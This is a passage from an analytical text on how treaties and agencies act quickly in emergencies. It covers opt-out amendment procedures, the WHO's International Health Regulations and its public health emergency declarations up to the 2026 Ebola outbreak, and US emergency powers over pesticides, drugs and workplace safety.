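A rule that states could not opt out of might not have worked better. Governments with large whaling fleets could have stayed out of the convention or left it, as Japan did in 2019 to resume commercial whaling. The opt-out kept them in the convention, where they still had to report catches and face criticism each year. The procedure bound states faster when they supported a change or had no strong view on it, but it did much less to restrain the countries that were hunting whales.

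The procedure also takes decisions away from national parliaments, a drawback that grows with the importance of the subject. Several treaties of the early 1970s put central rules in annexes that members could change by opt-out. The parties to the 1972 London convention on dumping at sea used this procedure to ban the burning of waste at sea and to phase out the dumping of industrial and radioactive waste. Gehring thinks such experiences may have led governments to restrict the procedure. Later treaties mostly left major duties to protocols, which need ratification, and kept the opt-out for details.

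The climate convention limits its annexes to lists, forms and other descriptive material of a scientific, technical, procedural or administrative kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts its fast procedure to administrative and technical matters, and excludes the rules on challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another. Governments will accept silence as consent to changes in a list of chemicals, but not to changes in who may search their military sites. The International Health Regulations are an exception, since the opt-out applies to the whole instrument.

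### Emergency measures on the high seas

The High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life in waters outside any country's control, also uses an opt-out for substantive decisions. States adopted it on 19 June 2023, and it entered into force on 17 January 2026. By late September 2026 it had 100 parties, according to the High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026).

Article 24 lets the conference of the parties adopt emergency measures when a natural event or human-caused disaster has caused, or is likely to cause, serious or irreversible harm to marine life in these waters. The conference must consult other bodies, such as those that manage fisheries or shipping, and may act only if neither they nor the treaty's ordinary procedures can deal with the harm in time. Because likely harm is enough, the conference need not wait for damage, but consulting the other bodies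 could take up much of the time saved.

Any party or the treaty's scientific body can propose a measure. The conference first tries to reach consensus. If two-thirds of the parties voting agree that further attempts are pointless, three-quarters can adopt the measure. The conference can also adopt measures between its regular meetings. A measure lapses after two years at most, and the next meeting must reconsider it.

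Decisions of this kind normally take effect 120 days after the meeting that adopts them, and Article 24 sets no shorter period for emergencies. During those 120 days a party may opt out, but on stricter terms than under the whaling convention. It must give one of three permitted reasons: that the decision conflicts with the treaty, that it discriminates unfairly, or that the party cannot practicably comply. It must also take equivalent steps as far as it can. The objection expires after three years unless the party renews it.

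The clause had not been used by early December 2026. The conference that would have to invoke it holds its first meeting in January 2027, according to the High Seas Alliance's *CBD COP-17 Briefings* (2026).

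## The International Health Regulations: from outbreak report to global alert

The World Health Assembly adopts and amends the International Health Regulations by the opt-out procedure. It rewrote them in May 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic. The new version took effect on 15 June 2007 and now has 197 parties.

The previous version of the regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS was a new disease, so no government had a duty to report it. The 2005 version covers any event that could spread illness across borders, including a chemical or radioactive leak. It also created a formal alert, the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which WHO's Director-General declares. Directors-General have declared nine PHEICs since 2009.

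### From a first patient to a declaration

The most recent declaration concerned an outbreak of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The first known patient, a health worker in the eastern province of Ituri, fell ill on 24 April 2026, according to WHO. On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in the mining area of Mongbwalu, where four health workers had died within four days.

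The regulations leave detection and the first assessment to each state. Its officials must assess an urgent report within 48 hours by asking whether the event is serious, is unusual or unexpected, could spread abroad, or could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, they must notify WHO within 24 hours. They must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza.

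States use this channel. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* records that WHO had posted 24 American events on a secure website by December 2011. Half concerned influenza, and the rest included an oil spill and contaminated supplies of the drug heparin.

The deadlines start only when somebody recognises that something is wrong. In Ituri the early symptoms resembled those of malaria and other common fevers, but Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Ebola virus, was causing the deaths. A response team investigated on 13 May, and the first 20 samples tested negative because the standard testing machine cannot detect this virus. The national laboratory in Kinshasa identified it on 15 May. The DRC declared an outbreak the same day, and Uganda confirmed a case in a traveller who had arrived from the DRC.

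By then health officials had counted 246 suspected cases. Symptoms can take up to three weeks to appear, and patients are not usually infectious until they do, so the virus had almost certainly been spreading before 24 April.

WHO may act on news stories, doctors' messages and reports from other countries without waiting for the affected government to notify it. It asks that government to verify the report, and the government must at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the risk justifies it. A government therefore gains less by keeping quiet than it did under the old rules.

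The Director-General then decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The Director-General must consult the affected government and weigh the scientific evidence. An Emergency Committee of outside experts, chosen by the Director-General for each event, only advises. If the affected government agrees that the event is a PHEIC, the Director-General can declare it at once and ask the committee afterwards what to recommend.

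Until 2026, Directors-General had always heard from the committee before declaring a PHEIC. On 17 May that year, two days after the laboratory result, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one without waiting for the committee to meet. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the reasons. Two travellers with no apparent link to each other had tested positive in Kampala, and eight of the first 13 samples in one set from Ituri were positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the official count. There was also no approved vaccine or treatment.

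The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the declaration, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Declaring before the committee met therefore saved about two days.

### Recommendations that do not bind

After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed. On 22 May 2026, the Director-General advised the DRC and Uganda to isolate patients, monitor their contacts for 21 days and screen departing travellers. The Director-General also advised neighbouring countries to prepare laboratories and response teams, and advised against suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers from the affected countries.

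These recommendations are only advice, so a government can ignore them without breaking the regulations. But the regulations restrict some measures that go beyond WHO's advice. A state that turns travellers away, or holds them for more than 24 hours, must normally send WHO its reasons within 48 hours of acting. WHO can then ask it to reconsider but cannot overrule it.

The firmest duties come early, when states must watch for outbreaks, assess and report them, and answer questions about them. After the alert, each government decides what to do. A PHEIC gives WHO no power to enter a country or close a border, but it can bring money, staff and political attention, and it triggers provisions in some national laws and funding schemes.

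### The 2022 and 2024 amendments

COVID-19 led WHO's members to reopen the regulations. The United States proposed broad changes in January 2022, but that May the members could agree only on a faster timetable for future amendments. They cut the time before an amendment takes effect from 24 months to 12, counted from the Director-General's notice to states, and the time states have to reject it from 18 months to 10. This change was itself subject to the old timetable, so it did not take effect until 31 May 2024.

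The next day the members adopted a much larger set of amendments, distilled from more than 300 proposals. The Director-General notified states nearly four months later, on 19 September 2024. The amendments took effect exactly a year after that notice, a little over fifteen months after their adoption.

Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had rejected the faster timetable, so the 2024 amendments were due to take effect for them on 19 September 2026. The reform saved most states a year, but the amendments still took effect more than five and a half years after the first reports from Wuhan. States spent most of that time proposing and negotiating them.

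Eleven governments rejected the 2024 amendments. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States had political objections, mostly about national sovereignty. The other seven, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines, said they needed their parliaments' approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it.

A drawback of the short deadline is that a government unable to consult its parliament in ten months may object simply to gain time. Some of the seven that objected might have accepted the amendments if they had still had eighteen months.

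The best-known addition is a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a PHEIC that a communicable disease has caused, and the event must meet four further conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
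- It requires rapid, equitable and stronger international action that involves all parts of government and society.

The Director-General declares a pandemic emergency by the same process as a PHEIC, and the resulting recommendations do not bind states either. The amendments also give WHO more work on fair access to vaccines, medicines and other health products, but this work applies during an ordinary PHEIC too. For now the new level is mainly a clearer signal. It will have more legal effect if the Pandemic Agreement enters into force, because that treaty relies on the Director-General's decision. In May 2026 Tedros concluded that the Ebola epidemic did not meet the conditions for a pandemic emergency.

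Other amendments require each state to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. They also create a committee of the parties to support implementation. The United States and the European Union had wanted the committee to focus more on compliance, but the members agreed on a supporting and advisory role.

### Nine declarations

The table lists every PHEIC up to early December 2026. The earliest report is the first report WHO received of the event that led to the declaration, whether or not it was a formal notification. Polio and the 2024 mpox emergency have no such date because both grew out of long-running outbreaks.

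| Emergency | Earliest report to WHO | First committee meeting | PHEIC declared | Days from report to declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 13 |
| Polio | – | 28 April 2014 | 5 May 2014 | – |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| Birth defects linked to Zika | 30 October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 1 February 2016 | 94 |
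| Ebola, eastern DRC | 1 August 2018 | 17 October 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |
| Mpox, new strain | – | 14 August 2024 | 14 August 2024 | – |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 |

No new PHEIC began in 2025, and the second mpox emergency ended that September. The polio emergency has lasted more than twelve years. Its committee met for the 45th time in May 2026, and the Director-General then extended the recommendations again, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*.

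The median wait for a declaration among the seven dated cases was 77 days. Under the same rules, the wait was less than two weeks in 2009 and 2026 but almost a year in 2018–19. The rules set deadlines in hours for states to report, but none for the Director-General to call the committee. In West Africa, 136 of the 138 days passed before the committee first met, and by then Ebola had been spreading in three countries for months.

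The delay in eastern DRC had a different cause. The committee met in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, and advised against a declaration each time. In April it reasoned that a PHEIC would bring no added benefit, although added benefit is not one of the criteria in the regulations. In June, after cases had reached Uganda and more than 1,400 people had died, members judged the overall risk of international spread to be low and worried about damage to the Congolese economy. The declaration came on 17 July, three days after a case in Goma, a city of about a million people with an international airport.

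Ebola disease returned to the same region in 2026, and this time WHO declared a PHEIC 338 days sooner. Despite the faster declaration, the second epidemic had already overtaken the first by mid-August, when WHO counted 5,021 confirmed cases, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026). Tedros told the committee that the virus had had "a big head start" and that responders were still catching up. By 17 November the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

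The later epidemic was harder to fight, so the comparison does not show that the early declaration was useless. Responders in 2018 had an effective vaccine against the species of Ebola virus they faced, but in 2026 they had none, and the standard test did not work. Armed conflict hampered both responses. In the three weeks before mid-November, 452 of the 720 reported deaths happened outside treatment centres, so many patients were still reaching care too late or not at all.

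The record outside the DRC is better. Uganda had found no new cases since 16 July, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) praised its rapid control of the virus. By mid-November Kenya and Nigeria, which had also confirmed cases, were counting down the 42 days they needed to declare their outbreaks over. An international alert should help most in countries like these, which have time to prepare. But Uganda confirmed its first case before the PHEIC was declared and had fought Ebola many times, so its success may owe little to the declaration.

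### Whether outbreaks now come to light sooner

The regulations could also save time without any declaration, by making governments look for outbreaks and report them. Chan and colleagues made the first large attempt to measure this in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (2010). They collected records of outbreaks that WHO had confirmed between 1996 and 2009. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, they could establish a start date for 281 of 398 outbreaks, and cholera made up 29%.

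The median time from the start of an outbreak was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication. Both delays shrank over the period. A co-author, writing in MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge*, put the median time to discovery at 30 days in 1996 and 14 in 2008. He added that there was still no evidence that faster detection improved outcomes.

*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) extended the data by five years, to 347 outbreaks. The median times over the whole period were 20 days to discovery, 32 to public communication, 36 to laboratory confirmation and 49 to a report by WHO. Progress had slowed since 2010.

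Kluberg and colleagues also compared outbreaks before and after 15 June 2007, when the new regulations took effect. The hazard ratio for discovery was 1.84, which means that an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to be discovered on any given day after that date than before it. If the daily chance of discovery stays the same throughout an outbreak, this ratio implies that the average delay fell by about 46%. Kluberg and colleagues mistakenly describe the ratio as an 84% reduction in delay.

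That is a large improvement, but the 2007 date may have little to do with it. Discovery was getting faster throughout the period, by about 5.5% a year on the same measure. If outbreaks were spread evenly over the nineteen years, those after any dividing date would have happened an average of nine and a half years later than those before it. A steady trend with no jump in 2007 would therefore produce a ratio of about 1.66. That is within the study's margin of error, 1.44 to 2.35, so the result fits a steady trend as well as it fits a sudden effect of the regulations.

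The researchers tried other dividing dates and found the largest improvement at June 2005, with a ratio of 2.01. The Assembly had adopted the regulations the month before, so some governments may have started preparing early. But SARS had also frightened governments into spending on surveillance, and the spread of avian influenza in Asia gave them another reason to do so. The margins of error for 2005 and 2007 overlap too much for either year to be identified as a turning point.

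The pattern across stages also makes it harder to credit the regulations. Their most specific duty is to report, yet public communication showed no significant change after June 2007. Governments may, however, have been sending WHO confidential notices sooner without telling the public. A later study, *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region*, measured notification itself. It covered 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019 and found that detection became faster while notification became slower.

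The strongest evidence for the regulations comes from the longest delays in discovering outbreaks. Before 2007, an average of 2.5 outbreaks a year went undiscovered for more than 102 days, and after 2007 none did. A legal duty to maintain basic surveillance could plausibly have this effect, since it requires the largest improvements from countries that had the least surveillance. But growing internet access could have had the same effect.

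The internet may account for much of the overall trend. Kluberg and colleagues cite earlier work that linked shorter reporting delays to a freer press and wider internet use. They also dated discovery partly by the first mention in online monitoring systems, including HealthMap, which started only in 2006. Having more sources makes an early mention easier to find, so measured delays could shrink even if doctors and officials were no quicker.

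Economic and social development also mattered. The median time to discovery was 5 days in the countries that had climbed furthest in the United Nations' development rankings since 1990 and 26 days in those that had fallen furthest. Better laboratories may also have helped, since the time to laboratory confirmation fell by about 3.6% a year by the study's measure.

*Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*, a study of the 2009 influenza pandemic, concluded that more urgent testing in California could have brought the global alert forward by about a week, to 18 April. By then the virus had already spread through Mexico and the United States. Recognition could have taken much longer without the international exchange of information, but according to the study, the size of that effect could not be quantified.

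Newer work measures each outbreak against the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the responsible authority and seven days to complete the first response. The results from five countries and from Thailand, described earlier, show that officials often miss at least one of these deadlines. The response to the Ituri outbreak also exceeded the eight days allowed for detection and notification together. Eleven days passed between the first known symptoms and the alert to WHO, and the true gap was probably longer.

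The target helps managers see which stage is slow, but these studies don't compare results with a time or place without the regulations. Poor records also weaken the evidence. In Uganda, *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* found complete documentation for only 82 of 129 eligible outbreaks, and officials probably document the better-run responses more fully. In October 2026, WHO (2026) set a more ambitious goal for every country to be able to detect and understand a new threat within 24 hours by 2030.

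Together, these studies suggest that detection improved gradually and that the regulations may have contributed, but they do not show a jump that would justify giving the regulations most of the credit.

### COVID-19 and the lost month

The first stages went fairly quickly for COVID-19. On 31 December 2019 WHO's office in China picked up a public statement by the Wuhan health authorities about pneumonia cases. WHO asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received some on 3 January. The rule on unofficial reports let WHO start the process before a formal notification. But the rule could not make officials in Wuhan disclose everything they knew, and China did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was passing between people.

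The WHO's Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and divided over whether the COVID-19 outbreak was a public health emergency of international concern. It met again on 30 January, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency that day, when fewer than a hundred people outside China had confirmed infections.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response reviewed these events at the request of WHO's members. Its chairs were Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. In its main report of May 2021, the panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one.

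The panel was harsher about what followed, calling February 2020 a lost month in which most governments waited to see what would happen when they should have been trying to contain the virus. Many took forceful action only in March, after their own cases had multiplied and WHO had begun to describe the outbreak as a pandemic. WHO first used that term on 11 March, 41 days after declaring the PHEIC, and it had no legal meaning under the regulations at the time.

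Tedros had already defended WHO in April 2020, arguing that it had raised its highest alarm when there were very few cases outside China and that governments should have listened. The critics' charge that WHO was slow and its reply that governments ignored it can both be right. But the eight days before the declaration were much shorter than the weeks of inaction after it. An alarm on 22 January would not have sped up the response of a government that was going to wait for deaths at home before acting.

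Some governments acted early. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December, a month before the declaration, although it was not a member of WHO. It had suffered badly from SARS, and that experience seems to have mattered more than the formal alert. Governments that received the same warning on the same day responded weeks apart, so the differences in timing must have other causes.

The panel also thought the regulations themselves held WHO back. It wanted WHO to be able to publish information about an outbreak without the government's approval and to send investigators at short notice. It also wanted the Director-General to declare a PHEIC as a precaution, on less evidence. The 2024 amendments did not give WHO the right to send investigators into a country without permission.

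### An alarm with no lower setting

Many experts object that the alert is all or nothing. Before a PHEIC, WHO can publish reports and advise governments, but it has no formal intermediate alert. The Emergency Committee complained about this in January 2020 and asked WHO to consider adding one. A committee that must choose between the highest alert and none has a reason to wait for stronger evidence. The long delay in 2018–19 is consistent with this explanation.

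During the talks on the 2024 amendments, WHO's members considered and rejected an "early action alert" for events short of a PHEIC. The new level they adopted, the "pandemic emergency", is above a PHEIC, so it doesn't help when a committee hesitates to declare a PHEIC. It might have helped in February 2020, when WHO had no stronger legal term to offer governments. But the committee was divided over an ordinary PHEIC that January and would have been unlikely to support a pandemic emergency at the same meeting.

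A lower alert level would have drawbacks too. Governments might learn to ignore it, or impose travel bans as soon as they saw it. In 2009 WHO also used a six-phase scale for pandemics, and critics accused it of exaggerating the danger when it moved to the highest phase for a fairly mild influenza virus. Adding levels gives officials more ways to warn early, but each decision to change the level can be disputed.

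### The price of reporting

A country that reports an outbreak may lose trade and visitors, which gives it a reason to delay. The regulations are meant to limit these losses by discouraging travel bans, but in 2026 they largely failed to do so. In its declaration of 17 May, WHO thanked the DRC and Uganda for their frankness and urged other countries to keep their borders open. The next day, an American order took effect that barred entry to many non-citizens who had recently been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan, according to CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States*.

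Jordan and Bahrain suspended entry on 19 May, and Canada followed on 27 May with a 90-day ban, according to Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026). Reuters reports that the declaration prompted governments to tighten their travel rules, so it helped to cause the restrictions WHO had advised against. On 31 May Tedros asked governments to reconsider, according to Tourism Update's *Countries tighten travel rules amid Ebola outbreak*. In June the United States instead urged European countries to adopt their own restrictions, and in July it barred American citizens in the DRC from flying home commercially until they had spent 21 days in a third country.

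The bans also led the Dutch airline KLM to cancel its flights to Entebbe, Uganda's main airport, because some countries would no longer admit crew who had recently been there. Fewer flights can make it harder to bring in staff and supplies. The European Union, by contrast, judged the risk low and declined to screen arriving passengers. WHO's advice may have influenced that decision, or European officials may have reached the same view on their own.

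It is less clear that fear of bans slowed reporting in this case. The DRC and Uganda both announced the virus on the day their laboratories confirmed it. Most of the delay came earlier, when health workers did not recognise the disease and the standard test missed it. Not reporting would not have fully protected a country from bans either, since the American, Canadian and Bahraini bans covered South Sudan, which had no confirmed cases when they began. But successful concealment leaves no record, so the cases WHO knows about may understate the problem.

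### Duties without penalties

The regulations give nobody the power to fine or suspend a state for reporting late or ignoring WHO's advice. States can take a dispute to arbitration only if both sides agree. There is also, in effect, no penalty for failing to build surveillance systems and laboratories, a duty many countries had not met by the original deadline of 2012. A country may fail to build them because it lacks money, and a fine would leave it with less.

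Penalties for late reporting would also be hard to apply. Someone would have to prove when officials knew enough to report, and the officials would have a reason to destroy the evidence. Downs's argument that deeper commitments need stronger enforcement applies better to travel bans, which are public and have a certain date. A government can expect some political benefit at home from imposing a ban, and the present rules require it only to explain the decision.

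Yet states have been reluctant to accept stronger rules. The 2024 amendments left WHO's recommendations voluntary and created no penalties, and four governments still rejected the amendments, largely on grounds of sovereignty. If a further amendment made the recommendations binding, the governments most inclined to close their borders could opt out of it. Rewards may be easier to agree on. A country that expected vaccines, money or staff to arrive soon after it reported an outbreak would have a reason to report early, even if some of its neighbours still closed their borders.

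## National powers to stop a product or practice at once

WHO can only advise governments after it raises an alarm, but a national agency can sometimes issue an order that binds companies the same day. In the United States, Congress has given agencies standing authority to suspend a pesticide, ban a drug, impose a workplace rule or ground an aircraft without a full hearing beforehand or a declared national emergency. One of these agencies uses its power routinely, while another went almost forty years without using its own.

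### Pesticides: the weedkiller DCPA

Companies may sell a pesticide in the United States only if the EPA has registered it. To cancel a registration, the EPA first announces that it intends to do so. The manufacturer can then demand a formal hearing and keep selling the pesticide until the case ends. The EPA expects such a case to take at least 18 months.

Federal pesticide law gives the EPA two ways to suspend a product before a cancellation case ends. The EPA can suspend a product that poses an "imminent hazard", but the manufacturer can first demand a shorter hearing, which one court expected to take three or four months. If the EPA also finds an emergency that leaves no time for that hearing, it can suspend the product immediately and without notice.

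A pesticide is an imminent hazard if using it during the cancellation case would probably do more harm than its benefits justify. The law does not define an emergency, but the EPA takes the term to mean that the harm would probably outweigh the benefits even in the shorter time a suspension hearing takes. Crowell & Moring (2024), a law firm, calls this a heightened burden.

The head of the EPA makes both findings. The suspension lapses unless the agency starts a cancellation case within 90 days. The manufacturer can ask a federal court to overturn the order or request an expedited hearing on whether the hazard is imminent. The suspension continues during the hearing.

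On 6 August 2024 the EPA used this power against DCPA, a weedkiller farmers use on broccoli, onions and similar crops. EPA (2024) called it the first such action in almost 40 years. According to a CNN report excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2024), the previous case was the pesticide EDB in 1983, but the EPA's 1986 emergency order against another weedkiller, dinoseb, fits "almost 40 years" better.

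Most of the dates below come from the order, published in the Federal Register (2024). Those for November 2023 and March 2024 are from Food Safety Magazine.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 1999 | An EPA review notes that DCPA probably affects the thyroid in rats |
| 2013 | The EPA orders the manufacturer, AMVAC, to submit studies, including one on the thyroid in developing animals |
| May 2021 | AMVAC submits a preliminary study to set the doses |
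| April 2022 | The EPA gives notice that it will suspend DCPA for missing data |
| August 2022 | AMVAC submits the full thyroid study |
| May 2023 | The EPA publishes its assessment of the risk to workers and bystanders |
| November 2023 | The EPA lifts the suspension for missing data |
| March 2024 | The EPA restates the risks in a letter to AMVAC |
| 6 August 2024 | The EPA suspends all DCPA products by emergency order |

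The study found disturbed thyroid hormones in rat fetuses at 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, a tenth of a dose that left the mothers' thyroids unharmed. The EPA estimated that some people handling the product received up to 2.42 milligrams. In humans, such changes before birth can permanently impair brain development, but doctors would probably not trace a child's condition to a pesticide years later. The EPA therefore couldn't expect a cluster of cases to reveal the hazard, and it depended on the study.

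Waiting for that study took about nine of the eleven years between the 2013 request and the emergency order. Without the order, the EPA would have had to go through a cancellation case, and DCPA would have stayed in use until at least February 2026. On those figures, the emergency power cut the delay after the 2013 request by about an eighth.

A lack of power does not explain the last fifteen months of delay either. If the EPA had sought an ordinary suspension in May 2023, a four-month hearing would have ended that September, eleven months before the emergency order. The agency instead negotiated with AMVAC. The talks led the company to cancel several products and to say in April 2024 that it had stopped selling the last one. But the EPA could not hold the company to this, and farmers could still lawfully spray the stocks they held until the emergency order banned use as well as sale.

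The agency also had to weigh the cost to farmers. It judged that most users could switch to another product, but that growers of bok choy, collards and kale had few good alternatives and could face significant extra costs.

### Drugs: fentanyl and kratom

The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, forbids all use outside approved research. To schedule a drug permanently, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) must normally obtain a scientific evaluation covering eight factors, invite public comments and defend its decision in court if someone sues. This can take years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues*.

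In 1984 Congress added a faster procedure that lets the head of the DEA place a substance in Schedule I temporarily when this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The agency needs to consider only the pattern and extent of abuse and the risk to public health, and it must give 30 days' notice. The order lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it for a third if it has begun permanent scheduling. The Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026) notes that courts cannot review a temporary order, unlike a permanent decision.

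The DEA used this procedure repeatedly against illegal versions of fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller, because chemists could alter the molecule and sell a new version whenever the agency banned one. The first versions appeared in 2013, and the DEA temporarily banned 17 of them between 2015 and 1 February 2018. While reviewing those 17, it collected information on at least 492 overdose deaths, according to DEA's *Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). Prosecutors could already treat a close chemical relative of a banned drug as if it were banned, but the DEA considered this less effective than listing the substance.

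The DEA then banned every fentanyl variant that fitted a chemical description, including ones nobody had yet made. It announced the plan on 9 November 2017 (DEA, *Department Of Justice Announces Significant Tool In Prosecuting Opioid Traffickers*, 2017), and the order took effect 89 days later, on 6 February 2018 (DEA, 2018). This was longer than the 30 days the law required, but the DEA no longer needed a separate order each time a chemist changed the molecule.

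The DEA could not make the ban permanent, because the class contains thousands of chemicals and nobody knows how most of them affect people. Filter's *DEA Bans More Fentanyl Analogs, Months After Class-Wide Scheduling* reports that the Food and Drug Administration never carried out the eight-factor analysis for the class, because nobody asked it to. Congress extended the temporary order on the day it was due to expire in February 2020, then extended it several more times. The last extension, in March 2025, ran to 30 September of that year, according to U.S. Congress' *Temporary Reauthorization and Study of the Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl Analogues Act*. Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025, according to Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). By then the temporary ban had lasted almost seven and a half years,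 though the DEA could have kept it in force for only three on its own.

The evidence that the class ban worked is limited. GAO, Congress's auditing office, found that police encountered fewer of the fentanyl variants that were not listed individually, but it did not determine why. The ban also covers substances that may be harmless or medically useful. The DEA approved all 28 researchers who applied to study them, but scientists complained about how long approval took. The 2025 act therefore simplified registration for much research on Schedule I drugs and let already registered scientists continue working on a substance after the DEA bans it.

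Kratom, a Southeast Asian plant that American shops sell openly, has been much harder for the DEA to control. In 2016 the agency gave notice that it would temporarily ban two kratom compounds, including the opioid 7-OH. It withdrew the notice after receiving numerous comments, although the law gave objectors no right to a hearing. In July 2025 the health department recommended controls on certain 7-OH products, and the DEA issued a new notice a year later. On 26 August 2026 it banned three related compounds (DEA 2026), but not 7-OH itself.

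On 9 October the DEA issued new notices that distinguished concentrated products more clearly from the kratom plant (Diaz, *DEA Reevaluates Regulations on 7-OH and Other Kratom-Linked Opioids*, 2026). The order on 7-OH is due to take effect on 9 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. Schedules Dec. 9 Effective Date for Above-Threshold 7-OH and MGPI Controls*, 2026), more than sixteen months after the health department's recommendation.

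The DEA had the same power, the same trigger and the same 30-day minimum for illegal fentanyl and kratom. Unlike illegal fentanyl, kratom has shops, customers and a trade association that can send comments to the government. Fentanyl was also far deadlier, but organised opposition seems to have slowed the agency on kratom even though the law gave opponents few formal rights.

Scientists and reformers can also object to emergency bans. In August 2026 the DEA moved to ban SR-17018, an experimental opioid, despite a legal challenge. Students for Sensible Drug Policy warned in *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement* (2026) that the ban could obstruct publicly funded research into safer treatments for pain and addiction.

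### Workplaces: eleven emergency standards

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets safety rules for most private employers. Its ordinary rulemaking is slow. For 59 major standards issued between 1981 and 2010, the average time from formal consideration to final rule was 93 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (2022).

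The 1970 act that created OSHA lets it issue an emergency standard without notice or comment, and the standard takes effect on the day it is published. The agency must find that workers face "grave danger" from toxic or harmful substances or from "new hazards", and that the standard is necessary to protect them. It then has six months to produce a permanent standard. Anyone harmed by the emergency standard can challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days, and the court can block it while the case continues.

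OSHA has issued eleven emergency standards.

| Year | Subject | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Asbestos | No challenge |
| 1973 | Organophosphorus pesticides | Struck down |
| 1973 | Fourteen carcinogens | Upheld for twelve, struck down for two |
| 1974 | Vinyl chloride | No challenge |
| 1976 | Commercial diving | Blocked |
| 1977 | Benzene | Blocked |
| 1977 | DBCP, a pesticide | No challenge |
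| 1978 | Acrylonitrile, used in plastics | Court refused to block it |
| 1983 | Asbestos | Blocked, then struck down |
| 2021 | COVID-19 in health care | Withdrawn before a ruling |
| 2021 | COVID-19 vaccination or testing | Blocked |

Opponents challenged eight of these. Courts stopped five completely and one in part, and only the acrylonitrile standard clearly survived.

The trigger could cover almost any serious danger at work, but Congress did not say how many deaths make a danger grave, or how soon they must occur. OSHA therefore has to justify its answer each time to judges who may disagree. In the 1983 asbestos case, the agency estimated that six months of exposure would eventually kill 80 workers. The appeals court accepted that the gravity of a danger was a policy question for OSHA, but found the estimate poorly supported. It also ruled that the standard was not necessary, partly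 because existing rules required respirators.

The six-month limit made that case harder. Asbestos kills over decades, so the harm from any six-month period is small and hard to calculate, even when the total is large. OSHA did not issue another emergency standard for more than 37 years.

In 2006 two trade unions asked the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for an emergency temporary standard on diacetyl, a butter flavouring that researchers had linked to a severe lung disease in workers at popcorn factories. OSHA later told the Government Accountability Office that the danger might have been grave enough to justify one. But food companies were already reducing their use of the chemical, which made it harder to show that a standard was necessary.

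COVID-19 led OSHA to use the power again. Its standard for health care took effect on 21 June 2021, almost seventeen months after WHO declared an international emergency. Virginia, one of the states that run their own workplace safety programmes, had put an emergency standard into force in July 2020, eleven months before OSHA. This suggests that federal officials could have acted earlier if they had wanted to. OSHA withdrew most of its standard in December 2021 because it had not produced a permanent one within six months. In January 2025 it stopped trying to write one.

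On 5 November 2021 OSHA published a broader standard, which required employers with at least 100 workers to ensure that every worker was either vaccinated or tested weekly and masked. An appeals court blocked the standard the next day. Another court revived it on 17 December, and the Supreme Court blocked it again on 13 January 2022. OSHA had promised not to penalise employers before 10 January, so it could enforce the standard for only three days. It withdrew the standard on 25 January.

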